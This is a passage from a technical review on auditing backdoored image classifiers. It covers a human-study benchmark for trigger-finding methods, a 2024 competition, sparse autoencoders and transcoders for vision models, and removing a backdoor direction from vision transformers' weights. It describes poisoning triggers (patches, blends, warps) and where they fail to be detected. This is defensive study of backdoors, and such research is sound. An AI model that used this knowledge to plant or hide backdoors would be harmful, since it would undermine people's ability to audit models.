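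5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source images at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class most.

Real photographs are easier to describe than synthetic images, but SNAFUE can only return images that are in its collection. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, the top ten images included the actual trigger in only two cases.

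### How often people recognised the trigger

For each trigger, each method produced 100 images, and the experimenters kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. A group of 100 paid online workers looked at these ten and chose which of eight options the images resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or kind. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and a tenth saw the images from all nine.

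The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged by type of trigger from the figures that Casper and colleagues report for each one.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, hidden neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, hidden neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
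| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Averaged over all triggers, people gave the right answer less than half the time with every method, in large part because of the style triggers. Without those, the average rises from 49 to about 70 percent for all nine methods together, and from 47 to about 65 percent for robust feature-level adversaries. For every patch and natural object trigger, people were right at least 69 percent of the time with at least one method.

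The best method varied from trigger to trigger, which makes it hard for an auditor to choose one. With robust feature-level adversaries, 98 percent of people identified the fork, but only 1 percent did with the version that used a fine-tuned generator. For the strawberry, the fine-tuned generator scored 69 percent and the original method 10 percent. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together. Their evidence for this is thin, because the combined output's lead over the best single method wasn't statistically significant. Extra pictures could also make a trigger harder to identify. Only 35 percent of people identified the strawberry when they saw the output of all nine methods, compared with 69 percent for the fine-tuned generator alone.

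Inspecting hidden neurons worked no better than inspecting the output neuron, and clearly worse with CPPN images. Casper and colleagues suspect that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the neurons they visualised also respond to unrelated things. If so, single neurons are the wrong unit to inspect, which is one reason to try feature dictionaries.

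They also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP. Its average confidence in the right option didn't exceed 21 percent for any method.

### The 2024 competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, the researchers ran a public competition on the same network for SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The main challenge was to beat the earlier record of 49 percent with a new method. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) attributes that record to the best method tested, but *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* states more exactly that it came from all nine methods combined. The record is an average across 100 people and all 12 triggers, so an entry could beat it without helping anyone find a style trigger.

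Filan had raised a basic difficulty with feature synthesis. Most pictures that a network labels "dog" show dogs, so a search for images with that label should usually return a dog rather than the trigger. The four featured entries dealt with this in different ways.

- RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, fine-tunes an image generator as before but penalises patches that resemble the target class. It also looks at how the backdoored network's predictions differ from those of a clean one.
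- FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, synthesises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and gives both the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a more realistic picture. The code that Moore and Shriver published asks for five typical images of the target class, so that the search can steer away from them.
- TextCAVs, by Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. A linear layer converts CLIP's embedding of a word, such as "fork", into a direction in the classifier's activation space. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of the class score measures how sensitive the class is to the concept. The method ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is than a clean one.
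- Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimises pixels directly with few restrictions and rewards variety among the results, in the hope that one of them will show the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow found that a class's ordinary features still tended to drown it out.

RFLA-Gen2 won with a new record. In the ranking on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. The scores Reese and colleagues list for FEUD on each trigger average 45 percent, so only RFLA-Gen2 can have beaten the old record. FEUD averaged 59 percent on patches and 63 percent on natural objects, but its 12.5 percent on styles was no better than guessing. Its caption for the clownfish was correct, and 92 percent of people recognised the picture. Its caption for the apple described someone holding a blue and green object, and 3 percent of people recognised the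 picture.

A second challenge asked entrants to name the four secret triggers, all natural objects, using any method. Casper and colleagues give the guesses in their competition report. Nguyen entered only this challenge and used the existing SNAFUE method.

| Entry | Spoon (ASR 24.2%) | Carrot (32.2%) | Chair (17.6%) | Potted plant (40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
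| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket (wrong) | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel (wrong) | white dog (wrong) | boxing gloves (wrong) |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, even though entrants had no list of options to choose from. Four of the five entries identified the chair trigger, which worked on fewer than one in five images. The two entries that found all four triggers were also the two that compared the suspect network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to show that the comparison explains their success, but it is an obvious way to separate planted associations from ordinary ones. For example, SNAFUE wrongly guessed boxing gloves for the last trigger, whose target class was "punching bag". A network can be expected to associate boxing gloves with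 punching bags whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

### Does success here predict success elsewhere?

Casper and colleagues used visible triggers, although they acknowledge that the most worrying triggers are those people can't see. They chose these because they wanted to test tools for human oversight, and people can't confirm a match with something invisible. Casper told Filan that the choice was mainly a matter of convenience and that he would welcome a benchmark with imperceptible triggers and automatic scoring. Because the triggers were visible, the results can't support claims about subtle warps like WaNet's. Even some visible triggers were hard to find, since no method reliably revealed the style triggers, which changed the whole image.

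Multiple choice can make a useless tool look good. The clearest case is TABOR, which scored 27 percent on style triggers even though its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people, forced to choose, picked the option whose texture was closest to the noise, which happened to be the right one. The format can also hide a partial success. On the fork trigger, the fine-tuned generator drew something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people tended to answer "bowl". Casper thought he would probably have answered "fork", because the stripes resembled tines and he knows how strongly networks react to stripes. He thinks trained users could probably do at least as well as the survey participants. That seems plausible for the better methods, and the guesses at the secret triggers support it, but scores close to 12.5 percent are best read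 as failures.

Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than natural faults, possibly much easier, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, as Casper and colleagues concede. But the strength of the link can't be the only factor. Elephant skin had an ASR of 100 percent, yet only 4 percent of the people who saw all nine methods' output identified it, while the much weaker natural-object triggers were the easiest to find. This may be because image generators and photo collections are full of objects, so methods built on them tend to return objects. Casper told Filan that the methods that did best had the strongest built-in assumptions about what a feature looks like, and that these assumptions could make them miss something truly strange.

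SNAFUE found some faults that nobody had planted. Pasting cats into pictures of photocopiers made a ResNet-18 label them as printers, and pasting young children into pictures of tandem bicycles made it label them as tricycles, presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training data. Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches between classes that the network already tended to confuse. In 963 of them, the best natural image changed the label to the target class in at least half of the source pictures. The method nearly always failed between unrelated classes. When they tried to make the network label clothing as traffic objects, only 1 natural image in 1,000 met the same threshold. Pasting also shows only that an image changes the label, so a person still has to decide which feature of the image is responsible, and in some sets of images several features were equally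 good candidates.

The benchmark also gives its tools more information than most auditors have, because the experimenters told each method the target class and, where it mattered, the source class. An auditor with a downloaded ImageNet model would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes, or for 999,000 pairs of source and target class, and then examine the resulting pictures, mostly for classes with nothing wrong with them. The surveys didn't measure how often people would see a trigger where there was none. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues call the benchmark "a basic sanity check", which seems about right.

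As of December 2026, no published work appears to have run a feature dictionary on this benchmark. The sparse autoencoder trial that Reese and colleagues describe used a language model. The closest method is TextCAVs, which also tests many directions in activation space but gets them from words that a language model suggested rather than from the network's own activations. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the discovery of all four secret triggers as a sign that the method could help with interactive debugging, in which a user tries one concept after another. This approach can find only triggers that someone thinks to name. A dictionary learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs would not need the names and might well include forks and chairs, but it would have had no examples of the smiley patch to learn from.

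## How a feature dictionary is learned from a vision model

Researchers who train feature dictionaries share Casper and colleagues' doubts about inspecting single neurons. They look instead for directions in activation space, each a fixed combination of neurons, and hope that each direction represents one concept.

### Why a neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. Some neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that researchers have studied neuron by neuron, respond to curves in two very different orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier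 to the original attempt to work out that network's circuits.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but stores three features, each as a direction of length 1:

- feathers: (1, 0)
- water: (−0.6, 0.8)
- written text: (−0.6, −0.8)

The first neuron's value falls by 0.6 whether a patch of the image shows water or text, so we can't distinguish water from text using that neuron alone, but we can using both neurons' values together.

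This works less well when several features are present at once. If a patch shows both feathers and water at strength 1, its activation is (0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with each feature's direction is only 0.4 because the two features partly cancel. Superposition therefore makes sense only if a typical patch contains very few of the features that the network can represent. The standard method for learning a dictionary relies on the same assumption.

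### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time. Training needs no labels and leaves the vision model unchanged. It goes as follows:

1. Run a large set of images through the vision model and record the activations v at one layer.
2. Encode each activation as a list of strengths, one per latent: z = ReLU(W(v − b) + c). The matrix W has a row for each latent, b is an offset close to the average activation, c shifts each latent's threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
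3. Keep only a few strengths above zero, using either a penalty or a fixed limit.
4. Decode by adding up the directions of the active latents: v̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …
5. Adjust W, b, c and the directions to bring v̂ closer to v, and repeat.

The original version uses a penalty and minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the latents multiplied by λ. The SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this: fixing the length of each direction at 1, or multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

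A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild the activation from a small first group of latents and from larger and larger groups, which encourages the first group to represent broad features.

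None of these objectives measures whether people can understand the latents. Researchers hope that understandable features are also the ones that reconstruct activations most efficiently, and they have to check this after training.

### One activation, worked through

Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the three directions above, and its encoder simply takes dot products with them. A patch has the activation (−1.1, 1.7) after the subtraction of b. The dot products are:

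- feathers: −1.1
- water: (−1.1)(−0.6) + (1.7)(0.8) = 2.02
- text: (−1.1)(−0.6) + (1.7)(−0.8) = −0.70

ReLU sets the feathers and text latents to zero and leaves water at 2.02. The decoder returns 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.212, 1.616). The squared error is 0.112² + 0.084² ≈ 0.02 and the activation's squared length is 4.10, so the water latent alone accounts for about 99.5 percent of the squared length. Averaged over many activations, this kind of figure is the explained variance, or R².

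A Top-K SAE with k = 1 would give the same answer here, but an L1 penalty lowers the strength slightly. With λ = 0.1, a strength of 2.02 gives a loss of 0.0196 + 0.202 = 0.2216, while a strength of 1.97 gives 0.0221 + 0.197 = 0.2191. The penalised SAE therefore slightly underestimates how much water there is. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it is one reason to use a fixed limit on the number of active features instead.

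Real dictionaries are far larger. PatchSAE, which Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) present in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, has 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers. The activations come from a version of CLIP whose image encoder has 12 blocks and divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches.

### Choosing what to record

The layer largely determines what kind of feature the dictionary can contain. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs at six depths of a 24-layer CLIP encoder. The early SAEs captured colours and simple textures, the middle ones objects, and the late ones whole scenes. Lim and colleagues saw a similar progression for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11 the leading latents represented the bridge, at layers 5 and 8 they responded to its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were hard to interpret.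 An auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger is a coloured square or a pair of sunglasses would probably need dictionaries for several layers.

A dictionary for a vision transformer can be trained on the CLS token alone or on all tokens. Training on the CLS token alone takes less data and produces a dictionary that is easier to read. In Lim and colleagues' comparison at layer 11, such a dictionary used about 25 latents per token, while one trained on all tokens used about 149. But a CLS dictionary can't show where in the picture a feature is, so PatchSAE uses all 197 tokens.

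Image activations seem to need more active latents than text activations. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit with more than 80 pre-trained SAEs, reports over 500 active latents per patch for CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token for the small language model GPT-2. The paper suggests several explanations, including that this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches, so each has to carry a lot of information. Training methods borrowed from language models may also be a poor fit. The count also depends heavily on the penalty, so the gap doesn't measure a fixed difference between images and text.

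Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of activation vectors, one per position in the image rather than one per token. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favoring those with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small ones. The dictionaries were two to eight times as wide as the layer, and training used five billion activations.

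InceptionV1's later layers split into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained each dictionary on a single branch to save computation, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches. The features already found remained valid, but a dictionary for a single branch will miss some of what the layer represents.

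### Reading a latent

A trained latent is only a number and a direction, so someone has to work out what it represents. Lim and colleagues first collect the latent's reference images, which are the pictures in a dataset that activate it most strongly across their patches. If these all show hens, the latent probably represents hens. They then darken the patches of each picture where the latent is weak. This masking can show that a latent with many dog pictures among its reference images actually responds to the dogs' noses.

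They also compute statistics for each latent. Activation frequency is the share of images in which the latent is active. Label entropy measures how many classes the latent responds to. It is calculated from the share of the latent's total activation that comes from each class, using the same entropy formula as STRIP. A latent that responds only to hens has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to three classes has an entropy of log 3 ≈ 1.1. High entropy can mean that a latent represents a colour, a style or written text, which may appear with any object. For example, one PatchSAE latent responded to the word "milk".

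The researchers could not make sense of many latents that activated rarely and weakly and had high entropy. This is a problem for an auditor, because a latent for a backdoor trigger might look much like these on clean images.

The choice of reference images also matters. Gorton warns that looking only at the images that activate a latent most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is, and so sampled images from ten evenly spaced levels of activation. Lim and colleagues found that a latent's reference images were consistent across datasets only if the datasets contained the concept. For example, a latent for hockey and skating gave unclear results on photographs of flowers and pets, but in a dataset of food photographs it activated on one with a hockey game in the background.

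Even a clear set of reference images shows only what activates a latent, and the classifier may ignore that latent. To test whether CLIP used its latents, Lim and colleagues replaced a layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and switched off selected latents. Switching off the latents most often active for a class made CLIP much worse at classifying that class. Switching off the same number of random latents had little effect until the number was large.

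### Are latents clearer than neurons?

InceptionV1 is a good test case because researchers had already studied its curve detectors in detail. Each of these neurons responds to curves in a particular orientation, but some orientations have no neuron. Gorton trained an SAE on the branch that contains most of the curve detectors and tested its latents on synthetic curves. Some latents closely matched known neurons, and others responded to curves in several of the missing orientations.

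The SAE also split a neuron that responded to two opposing curves. Of the three latents that contributed most to this neuron, two each detected one of the curves and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the latent for both curves weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger, which supports that suspicion. Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents selected examples, which show that an SAE can find missing features but not how often it does.

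Pach and colleagues tried to measure the improvement across whole dictionaries. Their monosemanticity score for a latent or neuron works in three steps:

1. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, turns each picture in a large set into an embedding.
2. The cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how alike the pictures are.
3. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the latent strongly.

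To test the score against human judgement, 71 participants compared pairs of image grids. Each grid held the 16 pictures that were the strongest examples for one neuron or latent, and participants chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers, and the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore reliable for large differences but not for small ones.

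At every layer of CLIP tested, the best raw neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent in the widest dictionaries scored 1.00. Width explains only part of this gap. When the dictionary had exactly as many latents as the layer had neurons, the best latent still scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and in the last layer about 90 percent of latents scored higher than the neurons they were compared with. Widening the dictionary improved scores throughout it only up to four times the layer's width. Beyond that, the best latents continued to improve, but the average latent got worse.

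A perfect score may not mean much, since a latent could get one by responding to a handful of nearly identical photographs. For finding backdoors, it matters more that a useful latent can score badly. The score compares whole pictures, so a latent that responded perfectly to a small smiley sticker could get a low score if the sticker appeared on photographs of trucks, frogs and kitchens. An auditor who used the score to decide which latents to inspect might discard the one that detects the backdoor's trigger.

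### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computes the next one. The small network in each transformer block, called the MLP, is non-linear, so the effect of a latent before it on a latent after it can change from image to image. A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to trace. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, an SAE learns to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. If x is the input and y the output, it computes

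z = φ(Ex), ŷ = Dz,

and learns to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖². Here E is the encoder, D holds the directions, and φ keeps a few latents active. Each active latent adds a fixed direction to the output, so a researcher can trace what it contributes. Whatever the transcoder fails to predict goes into the resulting circuit diagram as a separate error node.

A feature may persist through many blocks, and separate transcoders would tend to learn it again in each one. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, by letting a latent in one block contribute to the MLP outputs of later blocks too. The predicted output of block j is

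ŷⱼ = Σ Dᵢ→ⱼ zᵢ, summed over blocks i ≤ j,

where Dᵢ→ⱼ holds the directions that block i's latents add at block j. (A related design, the crosscoder, can share one dictionary between two models.)

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on CLIP in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* Their cross-layer transcoders explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. They then replaced the real outputs with the transcoders' predictions, which lets errors build up from block to block. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the original model with 32-pixel patches had an accuracy of 80.42 percent. Accuracy was 80.86 percent after replacing every MLP's output for the CLS token alone, but fell to 68.90 percent after replacing the outputs for all tokens. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better when replacing all tokens,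 at 70.10 percent.

The result for all tokens is more relevant to backdoors, because a patch trigger first enters the network through the image patches. Most of the accuracy loss came from the early blocks. Replacing only the last five MLPs for all tokens left accuracy at 80.44 percent.

The cross-layer version shows which blocks contribute to a result. At the final block, removing the most important source block's contribution for each image lowered accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, while keeping only the top four blocks' contributions preserved accuracy. But these tests removed the contributions of whole blocks rather than individual latents. The transcoders also leave out attention, which carries information from the patches to the CLS token, so they can't by themselves trace the full path from a trigger to a label.

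### What the reconstruction leaves out

Someone who reads only an SAE's latents will miss anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing one layer of CLIP with PatchSAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25 to 64.82 percent, even with all the latents switched on. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, explained variance rose from 31.3 percent with one active latent to 66.8 percent with 20 and 74.9 percent with 50. They chose 20 as a compromise because allowing fewer active latents made the latents more focused.

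Better reconstruction gives an auditor more active latents to inspect. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports results for a range of SAEs trained on the first MLP of a CLIP encoder. One explained 89.2 percent of the variance with about 57 active latents per token, or about 2,900 per image, counting each token separately. Another explained 98.7 percent with about 598 per token, or about 29,000 per image.

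The acceptable error depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and measured what a simple classifier could still do with them. Classification hardly suffered until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. These thresholds apply to ordinary images. A trigger that appears in one image in a thousand contributes almost nothing to average variance, so an SAE could meet either threshold and still fail to capture the trigger.

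Joseph and colleagues found that several of their SAEs for CLIP, in some layers, slightly lowered the model's classification loss, and they suggest that the SAEs remove noise. So an auditor can't assume that a reconstruction preserves everything the model computes just because it preserves performance.

### Dead latents

A dead latent never activates on any input. The L1 penalty encourages this, because switching a latent off always reduces the penalty. Once a latent is off for every image, ReLU passes it no gradient that could turn it back on. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20 percent of latents were dead in standard SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, trained on language models. They brought the share close to zero by forcing each latent's encoder row and direction to have a dot product of 1.

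The problem of dead latents can be far worse in vision models. Joseph and colleagues trained L1-penalised SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP's CLS token. In the third layer only 2.54 percent of the latents, about 1,250, were alive, even though training included a standard technique for preventing dead latents. The share rose to 29 percent in the seventh layer and almost 100 percent in the last. They attribute the trend to the CLS token gradually gathering information about the whole image. In early layers the token varies little between images, so a large dictionary has little to represent.

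Patch tokens showed roughly the opposite trend, with nearly all latents alive in most layers but only 56 percent alive in the last. The total number of latents in a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features it contains, and a dictionary size that suits one kind of token may be too large for the other.

### One feature, many latents

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides one feature among several latents. *Structuring Sparsity* argues that this happens with the curve detectors because the network has one continuous curve feature, in which position along a loop gives the curve's orientation. An SAE latent has a single direction and can't represent a loop, so the SAE assigns a different latent to each range of orientations. On this account, Gorton's new detectors are real, but each covers only part of a single feature.

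The proposed alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks. For each activation, it keeps the k blocks with the largest overall strength (‖z_g‖ for block g) and lets the directions within each block combine freely. On InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation. Its response across orientations can be split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn, and the first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value at opposite orientations, which may explain why some of the original neurons responded similarly to both.

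Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching block reconstructed 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape, compared with about 53 percent for the best-matching latent of a Top-K SAE. This comparison almost inevitably favours blocks, because a single latent can vary only along a line. The DINOv3 results are less open to that objection. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only two to four on average, and blocks of about that size described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did.

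Splitting makes a feature harder to judge or remove. If a trigger varies in angle, colour or position, its feature could be spread over several latents, each rarely active and none obviously important. An auditor who switched off only one would leave the others working, and might wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start can lead to a different dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) trained SAEs four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. It matched the latents of two runs one to one to make their directions as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was about 0.5 for a Top-K SAE on DINOv2. The second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another, where its closest match had a cosine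 similarity of only 0.58.

They interpret 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts recur and half are new. The average can't establish that, because it would also be 0.5 if every latent had a mediocre match. Language models show a similar problem. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a matching rate of about 30 percent for large SAEs, but reports 93.3 percent for its own dictionary of 15 latents. Small dictionaries may be more repeatable, but 15 latents would be far too few to cover what an image classifier can recognise.

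The archetypal SAE was meant to solve this problem by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. Its dictionaries were much more similar from run to run, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the similarity to the initial directions. Every archetypal run began with the same directions, taken from the centres of clusters in the data, while the ordinary SAEs began with different random ones. The table gives their results on DINOv2, where a lower distance means more similar dictionaries.

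| SAE | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most repeatable. When archetypal SAEs on a small language model started from different random directions, they converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, the distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. The original comparison doesn't show that the archetypal constraint helps. It may still help elsewhere, since the vision test used only pictures of rabbits and neither test tried many settings.

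Sharing a starting point makes results repeatable but not more trustworthy, because two runs can agree simply by staying near where they both began. If a latent recurs across runs with different starting points, that is better evidence that it reflects something in the vision model. An auditor could train several dictionaries this way and prioritize the latents that recur, though this takes several times as much compute. Failing to find a suspicious latent in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, since another run on the same activations might have found it.

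## How a trigger is represented inside a vision transformer

A dictionary can capture a trigger in a single latent only if the network represents the trigger along a single direction. If the network recognised the trigger through dozens of unrelated features, no latent would stand out, even in a well-trained dictionary. Karayalçin and colleagues used their knowledge of the trigger to look for a single trigger direction in backdoored vision transformers.

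Their models came from Wu and colleagues' benchmark and had 12 blocks each. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), with 1, 5 or 10 percent of the images poisoned. Some triggers were the same in every image, namely the BadNet and TrojanNN patches and a blended Hello Kitty. Others changed different pixels in different images, including WaNet's warp, BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colours, and SSBA, which hides a faint pattern specific to each image. The main averages cover the 33 models whose ASR was at least 90 percent.

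### Averaging the difference

The method takes pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger. If xᵢ is the activation at some layer for clean image i, and x′ᵢ is the activation for the same image with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

r = (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ).

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and adding the trigger to three images changes the layer's activations by (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4) and (2.0, 0.1). The average change is (2.0, 0.0). Averaging cancels the changes that vary from image to image and leaves the change that the trigger always causes.

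An average of this kind always produces some vector, so the experimenters tested by steering whether the network uses it. They added r to the activations of clean images and counted how many received the target label, then subtracted r from the activations of triggered images and counted how many got their original label back. The second figure is called recovered accuracy.

Karayalçin and colleagues tried two versions of the steering vector r, one covering only the CLS token and one covering every token, with a separate offset for each position. Adding the all-token version sent 93.7 percent of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it raised recovered accuracy from 2.1 to 53.8 percent. The CLS version was weaker, reaching 67.6 and 21.3 percent on the same two measures. They did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers at once, so steering can probably do better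 than these figures.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Weight orthogonalisation is a more thorough test because it stops the network from writing anything along r. After scaling r to length 1, the experimenters replaced each relevant weight matrix W with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

A component that used to add y to the residual stream now adds y − (r · y)r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (2, 1), then r · y = 2, and the new output is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with r. The experimenters made this change to the initial embedding and the output matrices of every attention step and MLP.

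The table gives the averages in percent, with the values before and after the change.

| Dataset | Models | ASR | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 2.3 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 2.6 → 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 | 0.8 → 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 2.1 → 64.7 |

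Removing one direction therefore disabled most of the backdoors and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Recovered accuracy stayed below clean accuracy, at least partly because the trigger distorts the image.

The blended trigger on CIFAR-100 was the exception. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, its ASR fell only from 99.5 to 53.9 percent. Every other attack ended below 5 percent, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9 percent average on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the Hello Kitty image covers the whole picture and looks different in each patch, so the network may need several features to recognise it. This can't be the full explanation, because the same trigger didn't cause this problem on CIFAR-10.

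Clean accuracy can also stay high when an edit damages the target class. The detailed results list precision and recall, apparently for that class. For the TrojanNN patch on CIFAR-100, at 5 percent poisoning, recall fell from 90 percent to zero, so the edited model no longer recognised any genuine member of the target class. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.1 to 81.6 percent because that class makes up one hundredth of the test set. For WaNet, recall fell from 75 to 14 percent. A model that never predicts the target label has an ASR of zero by default, so the low ASR in these cases doesn't show that the edit removed the trigger's feature specifically.

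Other results are cleaner, such as TrojanNN on Tiny-ImageNet at 10 percent poisoning, where ASR fell from 99.8 to 0.8 percent while recall fell only from 92 to 88. The averaged difference seems to mix the trigger with the target class, more in some models than in others. This could mislead an auditor using a dictionary, because a latent along a mixed direction would respond to ordinary frogs as well as to the patch, and on clean images it would look like a normal frog feature.

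### Patches and warps take different routes

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering at each layer to see where the direction takes effect. For triggers that are the same in every image, the all-token version of r worked from the earliest layers, while the CLS version did little until later. In these early layers, each patch token holds only its own part of the trigger. For example, the network detects one part of Hello Kitty in the top left of the picture and another in the bottom right, but has not yet combined them.

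For WaNet, BPP and other triggers that vary between images, a fixed offset worked less well in early layers, but the CLS version took effect sooner than it did for fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that warping an image or reducing its colours leaves small traces that the network can detect in each token separately, without needing the token's position.

In the CLS token, the ability to produce the target label usually rose sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA this happened around layers 5 and 6 on all three datasets. Two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same contrast on Tiny-ImageNet. CLS steering for a BadNet patch worked only in DeiT-S's last few layers, whereas for WaNet it began to work around the middle. (Swin-S has no CLS token, so the experimenters averaged over its tokens instead.)

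The best layer for a dictionary therefore depends on the trigger. A dictionary for the CLS token in a middle layer might capture a warp trigger but miss a patch trigger. A late-layer dictionary should capture both, but the trigger direction may be harder to separate from the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues note that subtracting r in late layers might work only because it stops the model from ever predicting that class.

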